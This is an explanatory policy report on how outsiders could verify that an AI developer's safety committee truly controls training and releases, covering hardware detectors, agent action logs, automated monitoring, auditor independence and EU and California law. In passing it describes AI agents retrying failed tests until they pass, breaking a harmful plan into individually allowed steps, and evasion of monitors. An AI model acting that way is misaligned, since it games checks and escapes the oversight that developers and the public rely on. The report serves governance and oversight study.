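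Newer work has added experiments and designs, but none that an examiner could yet install across Calder's data centres. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia AI chip and trained a detector to recognise permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods in which the chip was training a model, including when Kimpson tried to disguise the training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds.

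The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so the method would need a way to combine signals before a large data centre could use it. Kimpson also found that the detector can miss hidden training without warning if the operator tampers with the original recording of permitted work, so an examiner would have to supervise that recording closely.

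*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a device that would capture all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. Cryptographic proofs would require less trust in equipment, because anyone could check that a computation ran correctly without seeing its secret data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs need. Less demanding methods exist, but they either require trust in a chip manufacturer or give only statistical confidence.

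All these methods concern what the computers did. They could reveal an unregistered training run, but the examiner would still need the charter and minutes to find out whether anyone had the authority to approve it.

### Who repeats the tests

An outside examiner may visit once a year, but Calder could have internal auditors run the same tests more often. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists release approvals, escalation and override controls as things internal auditors could examine. It also notes that frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine some models almost a year after their release.

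The company can employ all its internal auditors, outsource the work, or have an in-house head of audit who hires outside specialists. The last option gives the auditors technical expertise while limiting how many outsiders see sensitive information. It does not make the auditors independent at Calder, where the founders can replace the board that the auditors report to.

The PCAOB lets external auditors use the work of internal auditors who are competent and objective, but expects external auditors to do more themselves as the risk rises. At Calder, internal auditors could compare approvals with release logs every month, while the outside examiner could handle the refusals, the computing records and anything that might embarrass the founders. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year, so that a company cannot prepare only for the ones it expects.

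### What a record must show when an AI agent acts

The tests so far assume that a person ran the evaluations and entered the release command. AI agents now do much of this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

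The estimate is rough. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks. Even if the true figure were half as large, an examiner who looked only at human decisions would miss a large part of the development process.

A person's instruction to an agent also leaves many decisions to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how. If Calder records only the instruction "prepare model K for release", the examiner cannot tell which tests the agent ran, which it skipped, or whether it retried a failed one until it passed.

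*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a way to control an agent's most consequential actions without recording every step of its reasoning. The idea comes from institutions such as medicine, where a doctor may think freely but needs independent evidence, such as a valid licence, before prescribing a controlled drug. It could work at Calder as follows.

1. The agent declares that it wants to release model K. A control system gives the request a unique code and lists the evidence it needs.
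2. The agent asks the testing system to confirm that model K passed its tests, and the company secretary to confirm the committee's vote. Each signs its answer with a secret digital key and includes the request's code and an expiry time.
3. The control system checks the signatures, codes and expiry times and applies a fixed rule, such as "release only if the tests are complete and the committee approved".
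4. If the rule allows the release, the control system carries it out or gives the agent limited permission to do so. It stores the evidence and the decision in a tamper-evident log.

The agent never holds the keys, so it cannot forge an approval. The code also prevents it from using model J's approval to release model K. An examiner can later repeat the decision from the stored evidence, which is much stronger evidence than a manager's recollection.

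Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept and described several limitations. As with signed minutes, the secretary's statement may be false. The system covers only actions the company has designated as high-risk. The facts may change between the check and the action, and an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that are each allowed.

For each delegated action, the record needs some information that this process does not automatically provide: who gave the agent its authority, under which instrument, for what purposes and until when. It should also identify the exact model, its instructions and the tools it used, and show what happened afterwards. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) recommends treating an action whose outcome is unknown as "uncertain" until a separate check confirms what happened. If the agent orders both of Calder's data centres to withdraw a model and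 only one replies, the record should not show the model as withdrawn.

Evidence about agents can also disappear when a supplier updates a model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes a credit experiment in which a routine update changed an applicant's score by only 0.0092, but moved it across the threshold for a loan. An auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the old refusal. Han defines the resulting "Verifiability Gap" as the amount by which the verification that a delegated power requires exceeds the verification that the retained evidence allows:

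gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The required amount rises as an agent moves from assisting a person to recommending a decision, acting with approval, and acting alone. The available amount can fall even if the company changes nothing, because an outside supplier may alter the model. Han therefore wants companies to renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. A company might struggle to measure either amount precisely, but the formula is a useful reminder that an earlier approval may not cover the agent as it now operates.

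### When human approval becomes nominal

Requiring a person to approve an agent's action does not ensure that the person controls it. A Calder engineer who approved 400 agent requests in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each on average. That may be enough to check a spelling correction, but not a change to the safety tests. Han argues that approval becomes "performative" when a reviewer can neither follow the agent's reasoning nor reproduce its decision.

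An examiner can look for this by comparing the time reviewers spend on easy and difficult requests, and by checking how often they reject or change requests and whether they saw the original test results or only the agent's summary. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, as it was for Calder's committee, because the agents may be very good. Planting faulty requests among the real ones is a better test. If reviewers approve 15 of 20 faulty requests, their signatures provide little protection.

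Anthropic relies mainly on automated monitoring because there is too much activity for people to review. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

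According to Business Today, the second system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000. Anthropic's agents therefore produced roughly 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, and people received about one in every one or two million. That rate of human review could be adequate if the automated systems rarely miss anything serious, but the published figures do not include how many transcripts they miss.

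It would be hard to tell whether the monitor misses violations by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Reviewers would need to read about 230,000 of them, and find no violations, to be 90 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100,000 contains a violation. Planting violations to see whether the monitor flags them is more practical, especially if the people who design them do not work on the monitor. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could run such tests.

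### What customers do with the model

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a military strike. Even a developer with a well-run committee and complete release records may be unable to answer such a question, because the relevant evidence belongs to the customer.

How much Calder can see and stop depends on how it supplies the model.

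| How the customer gets the model | What Calder can see | What Calder can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Through Calder's own service | Requests and answers, within the limits of privacy terms | The customer's account |
| Through another company's cloud | Whatever the contracts allow | Future supply, and perhaps current access |
| As a copy on the customer's isolated network | The delivery, and any reports the customer sends | Future versions |
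| As a file that anyone can download | Almost nothing | Nothing already downloaded |

Even a full log of requests may not reveal their purpose. A request to count the vehicles in a satellite photograph could help someone plan a road or choose a target. A customer can also split a task among several models, so that no single developer sees enough to understand it. If Calder closes the customer's account, the customer may turn to another supplier.

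Military use is especially hard to check. Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort, partly because governments do not want outsiders to inspect sensitive systems. A defence ministry could log every use of Calder's model and let a security-cleared inspector read the log. The inspector could then give Calder a short answer, such as "the model did not select targets", without revealing anything else about the operation. The answer would be reliable only if the log were complete, so the inspector would need to compare it with other records, just as Calder's examiner compares approvals with invoices.

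If the contract gives Calder no such right, Calder should claim committee control only up to delivery. It can record which version it supplied, to whom, when, and on what terms, but it should mark the customer's actual use as unknown. Calder's best opportunity for control comes before the sale, when the committee can insist on inspection rights or refuse to supply a customer whose use it could not check.

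## Choosing who checks, with what access and what independence

Somebody has to compare Calder's votes with its release logs, question its engineers and try to release the dummy model. Whoever does it needs access to the company, enough skill to understand what they find, and the freedom to publish it. Developers currently have a lot of influence over all three, because outside reviews are mostly voluntary. Brundage and colleagues point out that a reviewer who wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

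### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially almost everything, all year | Know the company well, but may lack AI specialists | Low, because the company employs them | Only with the company's consent |
| Hired auditing firm | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on records and controls, uneven on AI | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm, and on its other business with the company | Set by the contract |
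| Nonprofit evaluator | Voluntary, from a few days of testing to an employee's level of access | Strong on models, but teams are small | Donors may pay the bills, but the company controls access | From prior approval to publication with redactions |
| Government body | By agreement, or by right where a statute provides it | Varies widely between countries | Independent of the company, but exposed to politics | Most publish little |
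| Journalists and insiders | Insiders see their own work, and journalists see what people show them | Varies from person to person | Journalists have no stake, but insiders may have shares or a grievance | Journalists can publish, but insiders risk their jobs |

Internal auditors have the best access, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough for outsiders to rely on them alone. A hired firm may have other interests in the company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Another part of Anthropic was already working with Accenture to promote its tools to businesses. The companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict, according to WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

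Journalists can report things that reviewers are poorly placed to disclose. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Reviewers still negotiating their access had little reason to report this themselves.

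Skilled reviewers are scarce. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at nonprofits and government institutes. More than 100 of them were technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

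Calder's examiner would therefore need a company lawyer to read the charter, an engineer to test the release software, and a safety researcher to judge what the committee should have noticed in the test results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire such specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, so that nobody can blame a gap on someone else.

Reviewers also need time. WAMC reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but gave it four. A voluntary standard for evaluators estimates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Governance reviewers should face less time pressure, because most of the charter, minutes and logs exist long before a model is ready.

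### What each assurance level lets a checker conclude

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how thorough an audit is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The last column below applies each level to Calder.

| Level and duration | What the checker takes on the company's word | Governance records and interviews | What the checker could conclude about Calder |
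|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months | Nearly everything, including that staff follow the documents | Organisation chart, signed statements, interviews with key staff about who reports to whom | "The documents for model K require a committee vote, and we found no obvious breach." |
| AAL-2: months or longer | That the areas sampled are typical, and that nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Decision records, release checklists, escalation logs, and interviews in the safety, security, policy and product teams | "The committee voted before each release we sampled, and staff describe the process as the records do." |
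| AAL-3: several years | Little, though the auditor assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Any record or process, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety, and major decisions as they happen | "No major training run or release bypassed the committee this year." |
| AAL-4: continuous | Almost nothing, though unknown ways of cheating remain possible | Full access for several separate teams, with unannounced inspections | "This would be true even if Calder had tried to deceive us." |

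Calder's model H, whose test results reached the committee 20 minutes before the vote, shows the difference between the first two levels. An AAL-1 auditor examining model K would have no reason to look at model H. An AAL-2 auditor who sampled model H's decision record would see when the results arrived and when the committee voted. But an AAL-2 auditor could easily miss a training run that Calder had hidden.

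In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought that with heavy investment they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

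Deception limits what an AAL-2 audit can add. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies have real control, 30 lack it through carelessness, and 10 lack it and hide the fact. An AAL-2 audit passes 57 of the 60, 3 of the careless companies and 8 of the deceitful ones. An outsider can then be 84 per cent confident that a passing company has real control (57 out of 68). But 8 of the 11 companies that passed without real control are deceitful, and a second audit of the same kind would probably miss most of them again. Catching them requires different evidence, such as computing invoices or a protected way for employees to report what they know.

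### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

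In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, where Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

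METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers with only the public version could not have found the gap between it and the non-public version. Other developers could copy this check with little effort by giving a reviewer both versions and letting the reviewer say whether the public one is fair.

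METR also made its own assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The eleven-week assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

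Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said the information was commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought publishing a "roadmap" for going faster would increase the risks METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

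Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider cannot tell how much each one mattered to a particular deletion. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than redacting material without saying so. But they have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

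The assessment lasted as long as an AAL-2 audit and used some of the same evidence, such as computing data and interviews, but it addressed a different question from Calder's. METR's *Updates* lists the organisation's 2026 work, including reviews of risk reports, tests of models before release, and attempts to defeat Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring. None of this work is about who can stop a release.

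### Working inside the company

Under a separate arrangement that Anthropic announced in October, six METR staff have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

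METR was the only evaluator at this level when Anthropic announced it. CNA described two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, which then included SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is good on access but weak on independence, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot choose or remove them.

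Critics also worry that evaluators who share an office with the staff will come to think like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo described auditors who join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise their new friends. But Chiodo also advises that auditors mainly need access to people, so the risk is hard to avoid altogether. METR could reduce it by rotating its staff, as US law requires for the partner who leads a listed company's audit, and by having colleagues who never visit Anthropic review the conclusions.

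Companies also have good reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be a very attractive target. It may therefore be better for evaluators to work on company computers or in supervised rooms than to receive files, even though this makes it easier for the company to see what they are looking at.

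### The dismissals at OpenAI

Checkers who need to talk to people also need those people to speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them linked their dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

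Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). According to KJZZ, Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

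OpenAI disputes this. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

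Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator. To judge the case, an independent person would need the policy in force at the time, the investigation's findings and the messages. METR should have copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so OpenAI is not the only possible source for the messages.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The public evidence so far suggests otherwise. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test that found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, though the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

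Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw a colleague lose his job after talking to METR are likely to say less in their own interviews. If staff have reason to be afraid, an examiner should give less weight to an absence of complaints. A written rule would help by letting employees know in advance what they may share. Anthropic's rule allows staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, apart from listed exceptions. METR has also asked developers to permit private interviews, so that managers do not learn who said what.

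### Who pays, and what happened in Gujarat

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how this affects audit results comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system.

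1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose them.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution in response, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

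This is strong evidence that auditors hired and paid by their clients report what suits those clients, and that different arrangements can largely correct this. The researchers introduced the features together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund, for example, might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

Some of Calder's claims can be rechecked in the way a pollution reading can. A second examiner checking whether the committee voted before a release should get the same answer as the first. But two competent examiners might reasonably disagree on whether the committee gave the test results enough thought, so a repeat visit could not easily expose a lenient auditor. The Gujarat results therefore apply well to records and times, but less well to judgements.

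Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators who can understand their systems. The Gujarat plants had to let the auditors in, and random assignment would be pointless if AI developers could refuse the evaluators they were assigned.

METR is a partial exception to the pattern, since Anthropic chose it but did not pay it. METR relies on donations and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. WAMC reported that METR receives free use of companies' models and has disclosed that this, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Yet it published unwelcome findings about Anthropic while the company was preparing to go public. A reviewer chosen by the company can evidently be blunt, at least if someone else pays its salaries, but METR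 is only one case.

### Rating agencies and the market for leniency

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst resisted giving a bundle the top grade of AAA. The agencies were government-certified, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, while refusing the business would have lost them customers at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

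Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, expects the same from a market in AI auditors. The nonprofit Fathom has proposed that the government license private verification organisations, and that developers who pass their checks gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl argues that the verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. Customers might not object, because they would not bear all the harm from an AI disaster and could see light checks as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

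A pass is weaker evidence of real control when companies can shop for an auditor. The ordinary examiner described earlier passes 95 per cent of companies with real control and 30 per cent of those without, so a pass raises an outsider's confidence from 60 to 83 per cent. Suppose each company may try three such examiners, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the best result. Almost every company with real control will pass, but so will 66 per cent of the others (1 − 0.7³). Even though each examiner is as honest and careful as before, a pass then raises confidence only to 70 per cent.

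The analogy with rating agencies mostly holds, since developers choose their reviewers and much of any harm would fall on other people. AI is worse in one respect, because a bad audit would take longer to damage the auditor's reputation. Defaults exposed the false ratings within a few years, but a powerless committee may cause no visible harm for a long time.

Brundage and colleagues share much of Scholl's concern. They note that a fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. They propose several remedies, and the last column gives an assessment of how much each might have helped with the rating agencies.

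| Remedy | What it addresses | Would it have helped before 2008? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the auditor's financial ties | Readers can discount a biased report | Little, because investors already knew that banks paid for ratings |
| A cooling-off period before staff move between auditor and company | Auditors trying to please a future employer | Little, because the main pressure was on the agencies' income |
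| Limiting how much an auditor earns from one client | Fear of losing that client | Somewhat |
| Standard, published contract terms | Shopping for a narrow or easy audit | Somewhat, if they also revealed abandoned audits |
| An overseer of auditors that can revoke their accreditation | False passes | A good deal, if it acted quickly |
| Payment by someone other than the company | The client's hold over the auditor | Probably the most, if the payer also chose the auditor |

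Limits on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client fit AI badly. In other fields the limit is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would exceed both limits, with about 17 per cent of its fees coming from each client. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

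They are more cautious about who should pay, listing insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possibilities but recommending only urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses they cover. A levy seems more promising for governance. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund, its administrator could commission up to 30 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price.

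Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord in which companies pledged to hire outside auditors or evaluators defines neither who qualifies as an assessor nor what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

Someone other than management can choose the reviewer even if the company pays. California's attorney general can hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense to review certain changes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. The trust could easily use that power to give the company a reviewer that its managers had not selected.

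Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to make auditors innovate. This loss matters because methods for testing AI are immature. But the objection is weaker for governance, because comparing votes with release logs needs little innovation. Companies could continue to choose evaluators for experimental work on models, while a fund assigned the auditors who check whether the committee's decisions take effect.

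### Who checks the checker

An overseer can deter lenient auditors without repeating all their work, provided the fines are large enough. Suppose it repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false pass. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. With a one-in-five chance of detection, that fine would cost a lenient auditor $149,000 on average. If losing the client would cost the auditor $600,000, the fine would have to exceed $3 million to deter leniency.

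The overseer could instead revoke the auditor's accreditation, but this threat is credible only if other auditors can take over. Governments have avoided closing large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few firms, according to Scholl, and there are far fewer AI evaluators than accountants. The overseer would therefore need to help new auditors enter the field before it could safely remove a bad one.

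One can ask who checks the overseer, and who checks that checker, but each added layer is less valuable than the last. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies lack control and that each layer of checking misses 30 per cent of the failures that reach it. The auditor catches 28, the overseer catches 8 more, and a third layer catches only 2 or 3. If all three layers rely on the same meeting minutes, the third may catch nothing, and the money would be better spent on a different source of evidence, such as interviews with former employees.

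Checking becomes simpler at each level of oversight. An auditor has to understand a whole company, while the auditor's overseer only has to repeat a sample of audits and compare the answers. The overseer's supervisor only has to confirm that the overseer chose the sample fairly, published the results and punished the failures. In US financial auditing, the PCAOB inspects the auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the PCAOB. Congress and the courts can correct the SEC without knowing much about accounting.

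The chain of checks can reasonably stop when interested outsiders can make the remaining check themselves and the people at the top do not depend on those below for their jobs or income. Brundage and colleagues want an AI overseer to have several sources of funding, many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and perhaps directors appointed by several governments. They also suggest giving two auditors the same evidence and comparing their conclusions, which would test the auditors even before an overseer exists.

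METR is currently the last checker of the acceleration at Anthropic. Its donors, its reputation and rival evaluators give it reasons to be careful, but no donor or rival has publicly reviewed the redacted evidence. Anthropic could let the UK's AI Security Institute read the full assessment and publish one sentence on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion. This would reveal nothing to a competitor.

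## What governments require AI companies to record, and what they can check

METR read Anthropic's private risk report because Anthropic allowed it to. A government can pass a law that lets it see such records and punish a company that refuses or lies. How much this helps Calder's customers depends on what the law requires companies to record, who sees the records, whether officials can demand more, and the penalty for a false or missing record. Most AI laws cover how dangerous a model is, but few cover who could have stopped it.

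### The EU: records that officials can demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Under these duties, Calder would document how it trained and tested model K, but it would not have to record who approved the release.

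Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company can sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

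That chapter comes closer than most AI rules to requiring a record of institutional control. A signatory must define who oversees, manages and monitors systemic risk and who provides assurance about it, and must give these people adequate resources. The code suggests a board committee for oversight. The company's safety framework must describe these roles and whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to go ahead with a model. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

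Calder would therefore have to tell the AI Office that its safety committee votes on releases. But the code does not require it to say who can overrule the committee, so Calder could leave out that its founders hold 60 per cent of the votes, and any promise to an investor. The office would have to ask about these itself. It has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can use them in stages.

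1. It can request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must specify its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the company about fines.
2. If the answer is insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. A 2026 implementing regulation of the European Union sets out how the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this for it.
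3. It can require the company to reduce a risk. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that "in extreme cases" it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
4. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act's *Article 101*.

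The office sent its first requests in late August 2026. One group went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or taken part in informal talks. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq interprets the rules for models as stricter, with fines also possible for ignoring a request.

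The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), because it does not want to depend entirely on what companies submit. But testing model K there would not reveal whether Calder's committee saw the company's own test results before it voted.

Interviews would help more with that question. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but it covers AI systems, such as a chatbot Calder builds on its own model, and not the model itself. An inspector asking about the chatbot might still learn a good deal about the committee. Insiders can also contact the office themselves. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report concerns and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

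The fines are large enough to affect a company's calculations. Suppose Calder has a turnover of $2 billion, so the maximum fine is $60 million. Its false claim about its committee, which brought in $50 million of business, would stop being worthwhile if Calder thought the chance of being exposed and fined the full amount was above 83 per cent (50 out of 60). That is a high threshold for a fine alone, but a recall would cost Calder far more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects orders to stop using a system will matter more than fines in the first year.

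### California: a company's own rules become enforceable

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it reviews this work when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and which internal governance practices ensure staff follow the process. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

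Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking it. If Calder's framework required a committee vote before any outside use of a new model, Calder would have violated it by giving a large customer a preview of model F nine days before the vote, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework promised only that "appropriate leaders" would review each release, Calder would probably not have violated it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, although these are also easier for readers to criticise.

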